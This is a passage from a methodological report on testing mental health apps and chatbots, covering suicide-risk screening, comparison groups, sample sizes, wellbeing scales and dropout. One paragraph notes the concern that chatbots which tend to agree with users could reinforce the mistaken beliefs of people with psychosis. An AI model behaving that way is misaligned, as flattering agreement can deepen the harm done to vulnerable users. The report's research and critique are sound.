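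*Efficacy of BrighterSide, a Self-Guided App for Suicidal Ideation* (Josifovski, Torok and colleagues, 2024) tested the app on 550 adults and excluded nobody for being too ill. Two thirds scored in the high-risk range for suicidal behavior. The app reduced suicidal thoughts no more than a waiting list did, and rates of self-harm and suicide attempts did not differ between the groups. But only 69 of the 275 people offered the app completed the final questionnaire, so the trial is weak evidence that the app is safe.

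Burr, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, pooled 16 trials and found an effect on suicidal thoughts of 0.28 compared with waiting lists. Compared with usual care, the effect was −0.11 (interval −0.31 to 0.10), slightly favoring the control group. Too few of the trials recorded suicidal behavior to pool those results.

None of this refutes SPOT, because a trial of 550 or 692 people is too small to detect an increase of 8 in 1,000. SPOT detected it with more than 12,000 people in two groups. Wellness apps also usually contain breathing exercises and mindfulness, which few people would have expected to do harm. Until a large trial shows that it is safe, makers should not offer a course of coping skills to people with frequent suicidal thoughts unless a person follows up with them.

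### Groups with less evidence

The case for excluding people with psychosis rests almost entirely on a lack of evidence. Torok and colleagues excluded anyone diagnosed with a psychotic or bipolar disorder in the previous 30 days, reasoning that they were unlikely to be on stable treatment. In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*, Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues (2026) tested Terabot, a talking chatbot, on 35 hospital patients. They had no control group, admitted only patients in a stable condition, and kept a facilitator in the room throughout. Most patients liked the exercises, but this is evidence only about supervised use on a ward. Stefaniak and colleagues also warn that AI tools could reinforce a patient's mistaken beliefs. That is plausible for a chatbot that tends to agree with its users, and press reports have linked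 chatbots to psychosis, but no trial here measured how often chatbots reinforce such beliefs.

*Web-based intervention to improve quality of life in late stage bipolar disorder* is a trial protocol for a program designed for people with bipolar disorder, but it excludes anyone currently in an episode of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or depression. Participants must also be under a doctor's care and agree to let the researchers contact that doctor. An app with no staff can't copy that arrangement, so evidence from such a trial would not apply to it.

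*Eating disorders* need to be considered separately by diagnosis. In 25 trials with undiagnosed people who had symptoms or were at high risk, Linardon and colleagues found that unguided programs reduced several symptoms, with effect sizes of 0.3 to 0.5. Among diagnosed patients, they found evidence of benefit only for binge-eating disorder, because too few trials had included the others. Anorexia can be life-threatening, and an app cannot weigh someone or check their heart, so excluding people with anorexia from unguided programs is sensible even though no one has shown that the programs harm them.

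For *post-traumatic stress*, the reason to advise against self-help without human support is that it helps less: unguided programs did much less well than guided ones in Harrer and colleagues' analysis. The average result does not suggest that working through a trauma alone makes symptoms worse, but it is too imprecise to rule this out.

People with *severe depression* gain about as many points from an unguided program as others do, but they would gain far more with a helper. A program, at least a guided one, does not seem to make them more likely to deteriorate. In Ebert and colleagues' data, 5.4% of severely depressed people with guided self-help got worse, against 9.2% of controls, and the relative risk did not differ significantly from that in milder depression. A tool could reasonably admit severely depressed people who are not suicidal if it prominently recommends guided help.

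Of the 12 characteristics Ebert and colleagues tested, only education was linked to a difference in the program's effect on the risk of deterioration. Among people educated up to high school level, 10.2% of program users deteriorated, compared with 6.3% of controls (relative risk 1.72, interval 0.53 to 5.61). Among people with more education, 3.7% of program users and 8.1% of controls deteriorated. The difference between the two relative risks was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but with 12 comparisons there would be about a 30% chance of at least one result this strong even if none of the characteristics mattered.

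Ebert and colleagues suggest that some people with less education struggle with the reading and lose hope when they fall behind. But people with less education were as likely to improve as others, and about nine of them responded to treatment for each extra one who deteriorated. The researchers therefore advise against treating low education alone as a sign of high risk. Makers of self-help tools should write in plain language and monitor these users' results closely. All the programs studied had a human helper, so these users could do worse without one.

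Evidence on minors is thin. Ebert and colleagues included only adults, as did SPOT. In Burr and colleagues' analysis, three trials with 681 adolescents gave an effect on suicidal thoughts of −0.11, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.04, while adults had an effect of 0.15. Torok and colleagues admitted 17-year-olds only after testing whether they understood what they were agreeing to. Evidence that an app works for adults does not show that it works for a 14-year-old.

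### When nobody checks the answers

Researchers can enforce exclusions in ways an app cannot. In the Dutch trial protocol *Blended vs. face-to-face cognitive behavioural treatment for major depression*, interviewers check for psychosis, bipolar disorder and suicide risk. If the suicide risk is high, the lead researcher immediately phones and emails the clinician responsible for the patient. An app usually has only the user's own answers to a questionnaire.

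Suppose 10,000 people sign up for an app and 500 of them have frequent suicidal thoughts. A screening question catches 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500. About 99% of the 9,125 people who pass do not have frequent suicidal thoughts, but the other 100 do. Those 100 are now using the app, and some may take passing as a sign that they are well enough to manage alone.

Suppose half of the 400 users the screen turned away come back and change their answer, which takes a minute. The app then has 300 suicidal users, and the screen has kept out only 200 of the original 500. If the maker never links the two attempts, its records will show 300 users who said they had no suicidal thoughts. The maker may then believe its users are at low risk and look less hard for harm.

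Screening answers also go out of date within months. The protocol for *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, a trial of a Canadian self-help website, repeats the check every four weeks for six months. But people who report suicidal thoughts at one of these checks must leave the study, and those who fail the first screen see a page that says they are ineligible and thanks them for their time. A released app that did the same would lose contact with people when they most needed help, and would teach them to answer differently next time.

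Josifovski and colleagues sent ineligible people to a page about crisis services. Participants who reported a recent suicide attempt got an automatic email offering support contacts and a phone call from the research team, then a second email if they did not reply within one business day. Torok and colleagues offered a call from a clinical psychologist within 72 hours. Most of the six trials in the review *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Reduce Suicidal Ideation* also contacted people whose suicidal thoughts passed a set threshold. The safety results of these "unguided" programs therefore come from studies in which staff were ready to follow up with participants at risk, and a maker that releases its app without that follow-up cannot rely on them.

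A better design would give people less reason to lie on the screening questionnaire. Someone who reports suicidal thoughts could keep her account and lose only the exercises and open-ended chat. She would still have crisis numbers, a safety plan (a list of her warning signs, what helps and whom to call) and a button that connects her to a person. The app should explain why the rest is closed, ask again later, and treat it as a warning sign if she changes her answer soon after losing access. It also has to respond to mentions of suicide in chat, because some people will pass the questionnaire and bring it up days later.

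A safety plan is a weak substitute for a person. Of the 86 BrighterSide users who answered questions about their safety plan, only 31 had filled it in, and 25 of those had not shared it with anyone. Some of those who had not filled it in found it too confronting.

### Whether exclusion leaves people with nothing

Many suicidal people get no care. A review cited by Burr and colleagues found that only about 26% of people who died by suicide had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year. *Effectiveness of Mobile Applications for Suicide Prevention* reports that 30% to 70% of people at risk seek or use services. Some people avoid services because they fear hospitalization or stigma, and an anonymous app may be the only help they would accept. For them, a waiting list is arguably a fairer comparison than usual care, and the programs reduced suicidal thoughts slightly compared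 with waiting lists.

This is a strong argument against turning people away with a thank-you page, but a weaker one for giving them the full program. In SPOT, offering extra help was worse than usual care alone, and a person with no clinician has nobody to notice if the same thing happens to them. Screening out everyone with frequent suicidal thoughts also excludes many people who would have come to no harm. In SPOT's usual-care group, about 97 in 100 had no recorded self-harm over 18 months. But the program they lose has little or no demonstrated benefit over usual care, and they can still get crisis contacts and a way to reach a person.

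The objection is most persuasive for groups that trials have left out. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* reports that ethics committees worry particularly, and understandably, about the risk of harm to participants in such studies. But if researchers keep excluding people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, toolmakers will keep excluding them for lack of evidence, and those who get past the screening will be using a tool that nobody has tested on people like them. Josifovski and colleagues recruited suicidal adults without excluding anyone for the severity of their illness, and had researchers ready to phone those who reported an attempt.

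## Choosing the comparison group and the number of participants

After deciding who may join its trial, a maker has to decide what the comparison group will get instead of the tool. Researchers disagree so much about this that the US National Institutes of Health formed an expert panel on it, according to *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health*. A maker can start with the claim it wants to advertise, then choose the comparison group needed to support it.

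| Control group | What researchers learn | What distorts the result | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | How users' scores changed | Natural recovery looks like benefit | Almost nothing | None about the tool's effect |
| Waiting list | Whether having the tool beats being told to wait | People who wait improve less than they otherwise would | Low | "Better than waiting" |
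| Usual care | Whether the tool adds to what people already do | Care varies, and the control group gets no extra attention | Low per person, but many people | "Improves wellbeing", if the trial is long enough |
| Workbook or information page | Whether the software beats written advice | Reading helps too, which shrinks the difference | Low, plus the writing | "Better than a workbook" |
| Sham app | Whether the therapeutic content matters | A dull sham flatters the tool, and a helpful one hides its benefit | High, because someone has to build a second app | "The exercises themselves help" |
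| General-purpose chatbot | Whether a specialist tool beats one people already have | The chatbot's owner may change it during the trial | Low per person, but very many people | "Better than a general chatbot" |
| Guided version | How much users lose without a helper | Poor use and dropout make the versions look alike | High, because coaches need paying | "About as good as with a coach" |

### Getting nothing, or having to wait

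People who join trials of digital programs tend to improve even if they don't get the program. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups of 107 depression trials. Symptoms fell by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks and by 0.55 after 9 to 24 weeks. On the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5, these are drops of about 1.8 and 2.7 points. In the first eight weeks, control groups with severe symptoms improved by 0.57 standard deviations and those with mild symptoms by 0.12. A maker could therefore improve its before-and-after figures by recruiting people who are more depressed.

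A waiting list removes this problem but, as the trials of unguided programs showed, makes the benefit look larger. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) investigated the reason in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, using trials of therapies that all involved some human support. The average effect was 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. People who received therapy improved about equally in both kinds of trial, but people on waiting lists improved by only 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in usual care, so most of the gap comes from the control groups.

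People told to wait for help may put off changing. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested this with 185 problem drinkers in Toronto. Everyone received the same personal feedback on their drinking. The researchers told half that the feedback was the treatment, and the other half that it was interim information and treatment would follow in four weeks. Among people who had already started trying to cut down, those who thought they had been treated went from 33 drinks a week to 15, while those who thought they were waiting went from 36 to 21. Among the others, the message made no difference. The trial was small and exploratory, and the two groups as a whole did not differ significantly on its three planned outcomes.

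In *A Text Message–Based Intervention Targeting Alcohol Consumption Among University Students*, only 3% of the 129 students who had to wait for a program reported deciding to wait for it before changing their drinking, and 35% tried to drink less on their own. But 48% carried on as before, and some of them may have been waiting without thinking of it that way.

Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid waiting lists in trials of therapy for depression. Still, a waiting list tends to keep dropout low, and it is defensible in a first trial if the maker claims only that the tool worked better than waiting. It can't support a claim about lasting benefit, because the control group gets the tool when the wait ends. Waiting lists remain the most common comparison for apps. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues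 (2026) counted 60 waiting lists among 167 comparison groups, against 23 that received usual care.

### Usual care

For most wellbeing claims, usual care is the fairest comparison, because buyers want to know what the tool adds to their current lives. Researchers must record what that care was, but they rarely do. Tong and colleagues found that only 2 of 44 usual-care studies described it in detail.

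People who download a wellbeing app may have no clinician, so their usual care could be talking to a friend, reading, or asking a general chatbot for advice. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, told their no-intervention group not to use any chatbot for psychological help for three weeks. This kept the two groups more distinct, but people outside a trial are free to use other chatbots. A maker who wants to know what its tool adds to the help people already use should let the control group use anything, then ask at the end what they used.

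### Something else to use

Giving the control group a workbook means both groups have something to do and a reason to hope they will improve. McFadyen and colleagues had in-house therapists write a workbook with the same lessons as the app, in the same order, so that any difference in results would come from how the lessons were delivered. App users spent 3.8 times as long on the material, but symptoms fell about equally in both groups. Without a third group that received neither, nobody can tell whether the app and the workbook both helped or symptoms would have fallen anyway.

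Written advice is harder to beat than a waiting list. In Tong and colleagues' data, control groups given information improved by 0.53 standard deviations in the first eight weeks, compared with 0.23 for those on waiting lists, although other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* reviewed eight studies of digital tools for patients awaiting face-to-face therapy. The patients improved, but no more than others who waited or read a self-help book.

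In *A Smartphone-Based Intervention as an Adjunct to Standard-of-Care Treatment for Schizophrenia*, Ghaemi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2022) gave 112 patients either an app that taught coping skills or a sham app. The sham sent the same three notifications a day but opened to a clock counting down the weeks of the trial. After 12 weeks, symptom scores had fallen slightly in both groups, and the sham group was 2.7 points better on a scale from 30 to 210, a difference that could be due to chance. Because a countdown clock is so dull, the comparison should have favored the real app, which makes the negative result more convincing.

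A positive result against the same clock would have been less convincing. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) found 68 studies with digital shams, but no sham that researchers had validated beforehand. Of the 43 studies with results, only 11 reported how engaging or satisfying people found the sham. A sham can also be too engaging or beneficial. In a small trial of mental exercises for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the sham was the game Tetris, which may have been more engaging than the treatment and may have trained memory as well. The protocol *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management* describes a sham with dream analysis and "meditation-like" exercises. The exercises make the sham believable, but they might also help people.

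Researchers can test a sham before relying on it. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed the sham was a real treatment, and participants' depression and quality of life did not change significantly. A sham chatbot is harder to build because listening and sympathy may be part of what helps users. Few users will believe they are getting help if developers remove these features, but the sham may work as a treatment if they remain. Shams are therefore better suited to tools built around a specific technique, such as a sleep schedule, than to tools that mainly offer conversation.

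A general-purpose chatbot avoids this problem because it isn't presented as inert. Comparing a specialist tool with one also shows whether the tool is worth paying for. Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app with ChatGPT and found no significant difference on any measure. They had told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapist, which probably made it more therapeutic than it would be in everyday use. Free users also switched to a smaller model when they reached their message limit. Researchers who choose this comparison should record the versions people used, since the result may not apply to later versions.

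### When participants know what they got

A participant given a PDF knows that she did not get the chatbot. If she joined the trial to try an AI tool, she may be disappointed and rate her month more harshly, while the chatbot group may rate theirs more kindly because they expect to feel better. Both reactions inflate the tool's apparent benefit. Drug trials avoid this by giving everyone pills that look the same, but a conversation can't be disguised that way.

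The problem is worse when the outcome is a questionnaire, because the participants filling it in know which group they are in. Published quality ratings can obscure this. Kraiss and colleagues judged 97% of app trials to be at low risk of bias from unblinded outcome assessment, while *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* rated internet CBT trials at high risk of bias in how they measured outcomes. The ratings may differ because a self-completed questionnaire involves no outside assessor, although the participant's own answers can be biased.

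Makers can reduce differences in expectations between the groups by giving the comparison group a credible alternative. Researchers can truthfully tell volunteers that the trial compares two wellbeing programs, without hinting which one they favour. After a first session, they can ask everyone how much they expect the program to help, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the chatbot group averages 7 and the workbook group 4, the trial is partly comparing expectations. Correcting for this statistically is risky, because a good first session also raises expectations. It is better to try out both programs on a few people beforehand and improve the weaker one until expectations match.

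Researchers can also use assessors who don't know which group each participant is in, as Ghaemi and colleagues did. A clinician phones each participant, asks them not to mention the program, then asks about symptoms and scores the answers. At the end, the clinician guesses each person's group. If the guesses are correct well above chance, the blinding has failed. But clinicians still depend on what participants tell them, and they cannot judge how satisfied someone is with her life. Interviews therefore help more with claims about symptoms than with claims about wellbeing.

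### How many people

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect that researchers want to be able to detect. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect size² = 15.68 ÷ effect size²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, a 5% chance of a false positive when the tool has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

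Researchers then have to allow for dropout. In the trials that Kraiss and colleagues pooled, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups dropped out, so 25% is a reasonable allowance. To finish with 392 people, a trial must recruit 523 (392 ÷ 0.75). The extra recruits replace the lost numbers but don't correct any bias from uneven dropout.

| Planned effect | Where the figure might come from | Finishing, per group | Recruited, per group | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 |
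|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Therapy against a waiting list | 25 | 34 | 11% |
| 0.38 | Unguided programs against usual care, in diagnosed patients | 109 | 146 | 31% |
| 0.2 | Unguided programs against usual care, with no human contact | 392 | 523 | 80% |

Suppose a maker reads that therapies have large effects, plans its trial for an effect of 0.8, and conscientiously compares its tool with usual care. If the true effect is 0.2, the trial has about one chance in nine of detecting it. Planning for 0.41, the effect of unguided programs compared with a waiting list, would mean recruiting 94 people per group, and the chance of detecting the true effect would be only 28%. The maker might wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't work, or go back to a waiting list, where small trials are more likely to find an effect.

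A small trial that finds a significant effect is also misleading. With 25 people per group, the observed effect has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the tool's favour will be nearly three times too large, or more. Journals and marketing departments prefer significant results, so buyers are likely to see these.

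Kuta and colleagues based their plan on a trial of therapy delivered by people, which had an effect of 1.24. They estimated by simulation that they needed 16 people per group, and raised this to 26 to allow for dropout. The groups ended up with 43 to 60 people, and the app's effect on the PHQ-9, compared with no intervention, was 0.47. By the formula, detecting an effect of that size requires 71 people per group, and detecting an advantage of 0.1 over ChatGPT requires 1,568.

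Researchers can reduce these numbers by taking each person's starting score into account. This multiplies the number needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between starting and final scores. With a correlation of 0.59, which Tong and colleagues assumed, a trial that needed 392 people would need about 256. A maker should plan on this reduction only if it has good evidence for the correlation in people like its users.

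Software trials can recruit many participants at low cost. McFadyen and colleagues recruited 540 people through an online panel and paid them £9 an hour. At that rate, paying 1,046 people to spend an hour each on questionnaires would cost about £9,400. Panel members take part for the money, though, and may use an app differently from people who went looking for help.

### Showing that a tool is about as good

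Some makers want to claim that their chatbot works as well as a program with a coach. To support this claim, they need a *non-inferiority trial*, in which researchers first decide how much worse the tool could be and still be acceptable. The makers can claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the tool's shortfall lies below this limit, called the margin. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because a trial of ten people would probably find none even if the chatbot were worse.

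Guided programs beat usual care by 1.7 PHQ-9 points in the pooled trials, so with a margin of 2 points, usual care could pass as non-inferior to guided self-help. A common rule is that the new treatment must keep at least half the benefit of the old one, which gives a margin of 0.85 points. With a standard deviation of 5, this margin is an effect size of 0.17, and the trial needs 543 people per group, or 724 to allow for dropout. This assumes that the two versions are equally good. If the chatbot is 0.4 points worse, 1,936 people per group must complete the trial.

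Researchers must fix the margin in a public registration before they see any results. Suppose a trial with 240 people per group finds the chatbot 0.5 points worse than the coached program, with an interval from 0.4 better to 1.4 worse. With a margin of 0.85, the trial has failed to show non-inferiority. A maker who chose the margin afterward could pick 1.5, find a justification for it and claim non-inferiority.

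Sloppy research makes an ordinary trial more likely to fail but can help a non-inferiority trial succeed. If hardly anyone uses either the coached or the uncoached program, the two groups will have similar results. Dropout may also differ between the groups, since *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising* found that combining human and automated encouragement cut the odds of dropping out of treatment by about two thirds. Adding a third group that gets usual care shows whether the coached program worked in that trial. Bos and colleagues recommend a similar three-group design for trials of sham apps, with a waiting list or usual care as the third group.

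### Whether app trials are getting better

Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, scored 176 trials from 2011 to 2023 on 20 quality indicators. Only three indicators changed significantly over that period. More trials registered their plans in advance, and more reported adverse events, though fewer than 35% did so overall. Fewer trials reported that their app worked on iPhones or Android phones. Fewer than 20% of the trials were replications.

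Three unusually good trials from 2011 to 2013 made the early trials look better than they typically were. With those three excluded, there was evidence that more recent trials handled missing data better and more often analysed everyone they had randomised. These are worthwhile improvements, but Social Care Today's *Better studies of mental health apps needed* (2025) recounts that critics of the early trials had also objected to their small samples, short follow-up and heavy use of inactive control groups. A buyer can't assume that a recent trial avoids those problems.

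### What small early trials are for

Small trials are still worth running because researchers need their results to plan a larger one. Giving an untested chatbot to 500 distressed people would be irresponsible, and wasteful if most of them stopped using it on the second day. With 30 or 40 users, a developer can learn whether people understand the tool, how many return to it, how many fill in the final questionnaire and whether the chatbot writes anything alarming. The developer can also check whether participants find the workbook or sham believable.

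A small trial's estimate of the effect size is too imprecise to use for planning the number of participants. Pooled results from similar tools are a better guide. Kuta and colleagues describe their study as a pilot and state that statistical power was not a priority, which is reasonable. They also suggest that a larger sample might help the trends "yield clinically meaningful effect sizes". A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the estimated effect would be as likely to shrink as to grow.

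After a pilot, a maker may honestly advertise how many people tried the tool, how many finished and what they thought of it. If the maker publishes symptom scores, it should give the confidence interval and call the result preliminary, even if the difference is statistically significant.

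## Measuring wellbeing, use and dropout

A trial with enough participants and a fair comparison group can still fail to test a claim if it measures the wrong thing. Mood after a session is the easiest thing for an app to record, but people can feel better after each session without feeling better over the month. To test a claim about wellbeing over weeks or months, researchers need a questionnaire that covers whole weeks.

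### Two wellbeing scales

The WHO-5, a questionnaire from the World Health Organization (WHO), has five statements about feeling cheerful, calm and active, waking up rested, and having an interesting daily life. People rate how often each was true over the past two weeks, from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Researchers add up the answers and multiply the total by 4, so scores run from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3 scores 44. WHO (2024) suggests treating a score below 50 as a sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to check for a condition such as depression.

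WHO does not state the smallest change that matters. Researchers often use 10 points as the threshold, as in *Assessing change and establishing empirical cutoffs* and *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, both of which take the figure from earlier work. Each step on one question is worth 4 points, so a person has to move up three steps, or 12 points, to reach it.

The Warwick-Edinburgh scale has 14 positively worded statements rated from 1 to 5, giving totals from 14 to 70. The University of Warwick's *How it works* gives the UK average as 51 and the smallest important change as 3 to 8 points, depending on the method. Researchers using the seven-statement version must convert its raw totals before comparing them with other studies.

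The 3-point and 8-point figures come from *Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)* (Maheswaran, Weich and colleagues, 2012). The researchers estimated the typical error in a single score at about 3 points, so a change of 3 is larger than the typical error and a change of 8 is about 2.77 times that error. Because 2.77 is 1.96 × √2, 8 points is the reliable change threshold used to count deterioration. Both figures show when a change probably isn't noise, but not when people notice a difference in their lives, because the researchers had no separate report from participants to compare the scores with.

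The table compares these thresholds with an effect size of 0.2, the expected benefit of an unguided tool over usual care. The spread for the WHO-5 is rounded from a trial of patients with lung disease, *Reduced Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease–Related Utilization of Health Care Services*, and the other spreads come from the UK population.

| Scale | Range | Standard deviation | Effect of 0.2 in points | Smallest change that matters |
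|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | 0 to 100 | about 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Warwick-Edinburgh, 14 questions | 14 to 70 | 7 | 1.4 | 3 to 8 |
| Warwick-Edinburgh, 7 questions | 7 to 35 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1 to 3 |

The expected benefit is below the threshold on every scale, but it can still be worthwhile because the thresholds describe change in one person and the benefit is an average. If individual changes on the WHO-5 have a standard deviation of 20 and the control group's average stays level, a 4-point benefit would raise the share of people who gain at least 10 points from 31% to 38%. A buyer can judge "about 7 more people in every 100 noticeably improved" more easily than "4 points", though the maker would have to count those people in its own trial.

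The WHO-5 and the Warwick-Edinburgh scale are both reasonable choices for measuring wellbeing. The WHO-5 is shorter, but one of its five statements is about waking up rested, so a sleep app could raise the score without changing much else. The Warwick-Edinburgh scale covers how people function as well as how they feel. Its owners require a licence, and WHO's free licence covers only non-commercial use, so a company should ask before using either scale.

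Participants should complete a wellbeing scale the same way each time. The University of Warwick warns that people may answer more positively when someone reads the questions to them. In *Real-world data on uptake and use of digital mental health interventions*, patients filled in the WHO-5 themselves at the start but answered by telephone 4 and 12 weeks later. Part of any rise in scores in such a study could come from politeness to the interviewer.

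### Functioning, loneliness, reliance and other care

A claim that people function better needs a separate measure of functioning. *Responsiveness and minimal important differences of common disability measures* estimated the smallest important differences for people with depression and anxiety disorders. They were 3 points on WHO's disability questionnaire, 4 on the Sheehan Disability Scale, which covers work, social life and family, and 6 on a clinician-rated scale.

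Researchers can also ask about behaviour that users can count. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, asked users of the chatbot Ash on how many days they had left home in the past week. The average rose from 4.8 to 5.1 over four weeks. People joined between January and June and there was no control group, so better weather could explain some of the rise.

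Studies of loneliness should measure both how lonely users feel and how much time they spend with people, because a chatbot could ease loneliness while taking up time users would have spent with friends. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured both in 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, which a loneliness score alone would have missed. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

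Fang and colleagues also measured reliance on the chatbot with two questionnaires. One covers emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot. The other covers problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. Participants without a chatbot can't answer these questions, so to compare scores, a maker needs a control group that uses a different chatbot.

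Finally, a usual-care trial should record what other care people in both groups receive. If chatbot users cancel therapy appointments, the tool may be replacing better help, and if more people in the control group start medication, the tool will look less useful than it is. The study of patients prescribed digital programs collected this information in 20-minute telephone interviews after about 4 and 12 weeks.

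### One primary outcome, named in advance

A trial that measures all of this will produce many results, and some may favour the tool by luck. Suppose a tool does nothing and its maker tests it with eight questionnaires at three dates, which gives 24 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would significantly favour the tool would be 46%. The real chance is lower because people who feel less lonely also tend to sleep better and worry less, but it is still far above the 2.5% for a single comparison.

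Outcomes can also move in different directions. *Prevention of mental health issues in the young* describes a trial of an app for young adults that improved their knowledge of mental health but had no effect on stress. A maker could truthfully advertise the knowledge result and leave readers to assume that other outcomes improved too. Wellbeing fell in both the app group and the control group, so without a control group the trial would have suggested that the app made people unhappier.

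A maker should register one *primary outcome* before recruiting anyone, stating the questionnaire, the date of measurement and the comparison. *Roots and Shoots*, a pilot of a nature-based self-help program, registered the seven-question Warwick-Edinburgh wellbeing scale. For a wellbeing claim, the primary outcome should be a wellbeing scale, even if the maker expects a larger effect on stress. A maker that wants two primary outcomes can halve the significance threshold for each, which raises the number of participants needed by about a fifth.

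A single primary outcome will sometimes miss a real benefit, for example when a tool improves sleep but not overall wellbeing. The maker can still publish the sleep result as secondary and make sleep the primary outcome of its next trial, but it should not change its advertising to claim better sleep before that trial is done.

### How long to follow people

Since a trial has to last as long as the claim, a claim of lasting improvement needs measurements at 6 and 12 months.

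Earlier trials show why researchers can't extrapolate from early results. In the pooled depression trials, the advantage of having a human helper was gone by six months, which researchers would have missed if they had stopped measuring at the end of the program. In *App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators*, a trial of the Headspace app, benefits had already weakened by week eight. But unguided programs for depression kept most of their small advantage over usual care for a year, so makers can't assume that benefits fade either.

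Researchers should time follow-up questionnaires from the day they randomised each person, because people who finish a program early or late would otherwise answer at different times from the control group. They also have to allow for the period each questionnaire covers. The WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks, so one completed a week after joining includes a week before the person had the tool.

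More people drop out as follow-up gets longer, often at different rates in different groups. *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia* reports a trial in which 14% of the exposure app group had no data at the first follow-up. By the second, 43% of that group had dropped out, compared with 22% of people given a meditation app and 14% of those on a waiting list.

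### Leaving the study and stopping the app

Papers often use "dropout" both for people who stop using the tool and for people who leave the study. Someone can delete an app on day three and still answer every questionnaire for a year, while a daily user may ignore all the researchers' emails. Leaving the study creates a gap in the data, whereas stopping use is a finding about the tool, as long as the person keeps answering.

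The share of people who drop out of a study can differ greatly from the share who stop using the tool. Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, cite earlier work in which about 42% of participants in meditation app trials stopped completing questionnaires, while about 90% of ordinary users stopped using such apps within a week. Across the eight disorders they studied, Harrer and colleagues found that usually no more than 20% of participants left the studies, but people offered a program were 1.13 to 2.66 times as likely to leave as controls.

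Van Swearingen and colleagues put their questionnaires inside the app, so anyone who stopped opening it also stopped answering them. They analysed the 1,284 people who answered both at the start and at week four, and acknowledge that this favours people who stayed engaged. A maker can avoid the problem by sending questionnaires by email or text message, paying people for answering rather than for using the tool, and telling everyone at the start that they may stop using the tool without leaving the study. For people who still don't answer, the break-even calculation used for deterioration also works for wellbeing.

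### The effect of offering the tool

An *intention-to-treat analysis* compares all randomised participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they used the tool. It shows the effect of offering the tool, which is what an employer or health service needs to know, because it can offer an app to its staff or patients but can't make them open it.

Analysing only the people who kept using a tool can make it look effective when it isn't. Many makers prefer this analysis because those people seem to have given the tool a proper try. Suppose researchers offer an app to 100 people and give 100 others nothing, and the app has no effect. In each group, 50 people gain 12 points on the WHO-5 because of things like a new job or the end of exams, and 50 stay the same. People whose lives are improving have more energy for exercises and credit the app, so 40 of the 50 improvers keep using it, compared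 with 8 of the other 50. Those 48 users gain 10 points on average, while the group given nothing gains 6.

| People | Number | Gained 12 points | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the app, kept using it | 48 | 40 | 10.0 |
| Offered the app, stopped | 52 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Everyone offered the app | 100 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Control group | 100 | 50 | 6.0 |

The intention-to-treat analysis compares gains of 6.0 points in both groups and correctly finds no effect. If the maker compares only its 48 regular users with the control group, the app appears to add 4 points. With a standard deviation of 20, that is an effect size of 0.2, as large as the benefit expected from an unguided tool that works. A before-and-after claim with no control group would look even better, since the regular users gained 10 points, the usual threshold for a change that matters. The maker could also advertise that 83%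 of regular users improved.

Something similar may have happened in the trial of a round-the-clock telehealth service for lung patients. WHO-5 scores did not differ between groups in the intention-to-treat analysis. In the per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the study's plan, scores were significantly higher among those who had the service.

The Headspace researchers suggest that intention-to-treat analysis may have understated their app's effect, because satisfied users might have stopped meditating. It may well understate the effect of continued use, but customers will also stop when they feel satisfied, so it is still the right analysis for claims about what happens to people who get the app.

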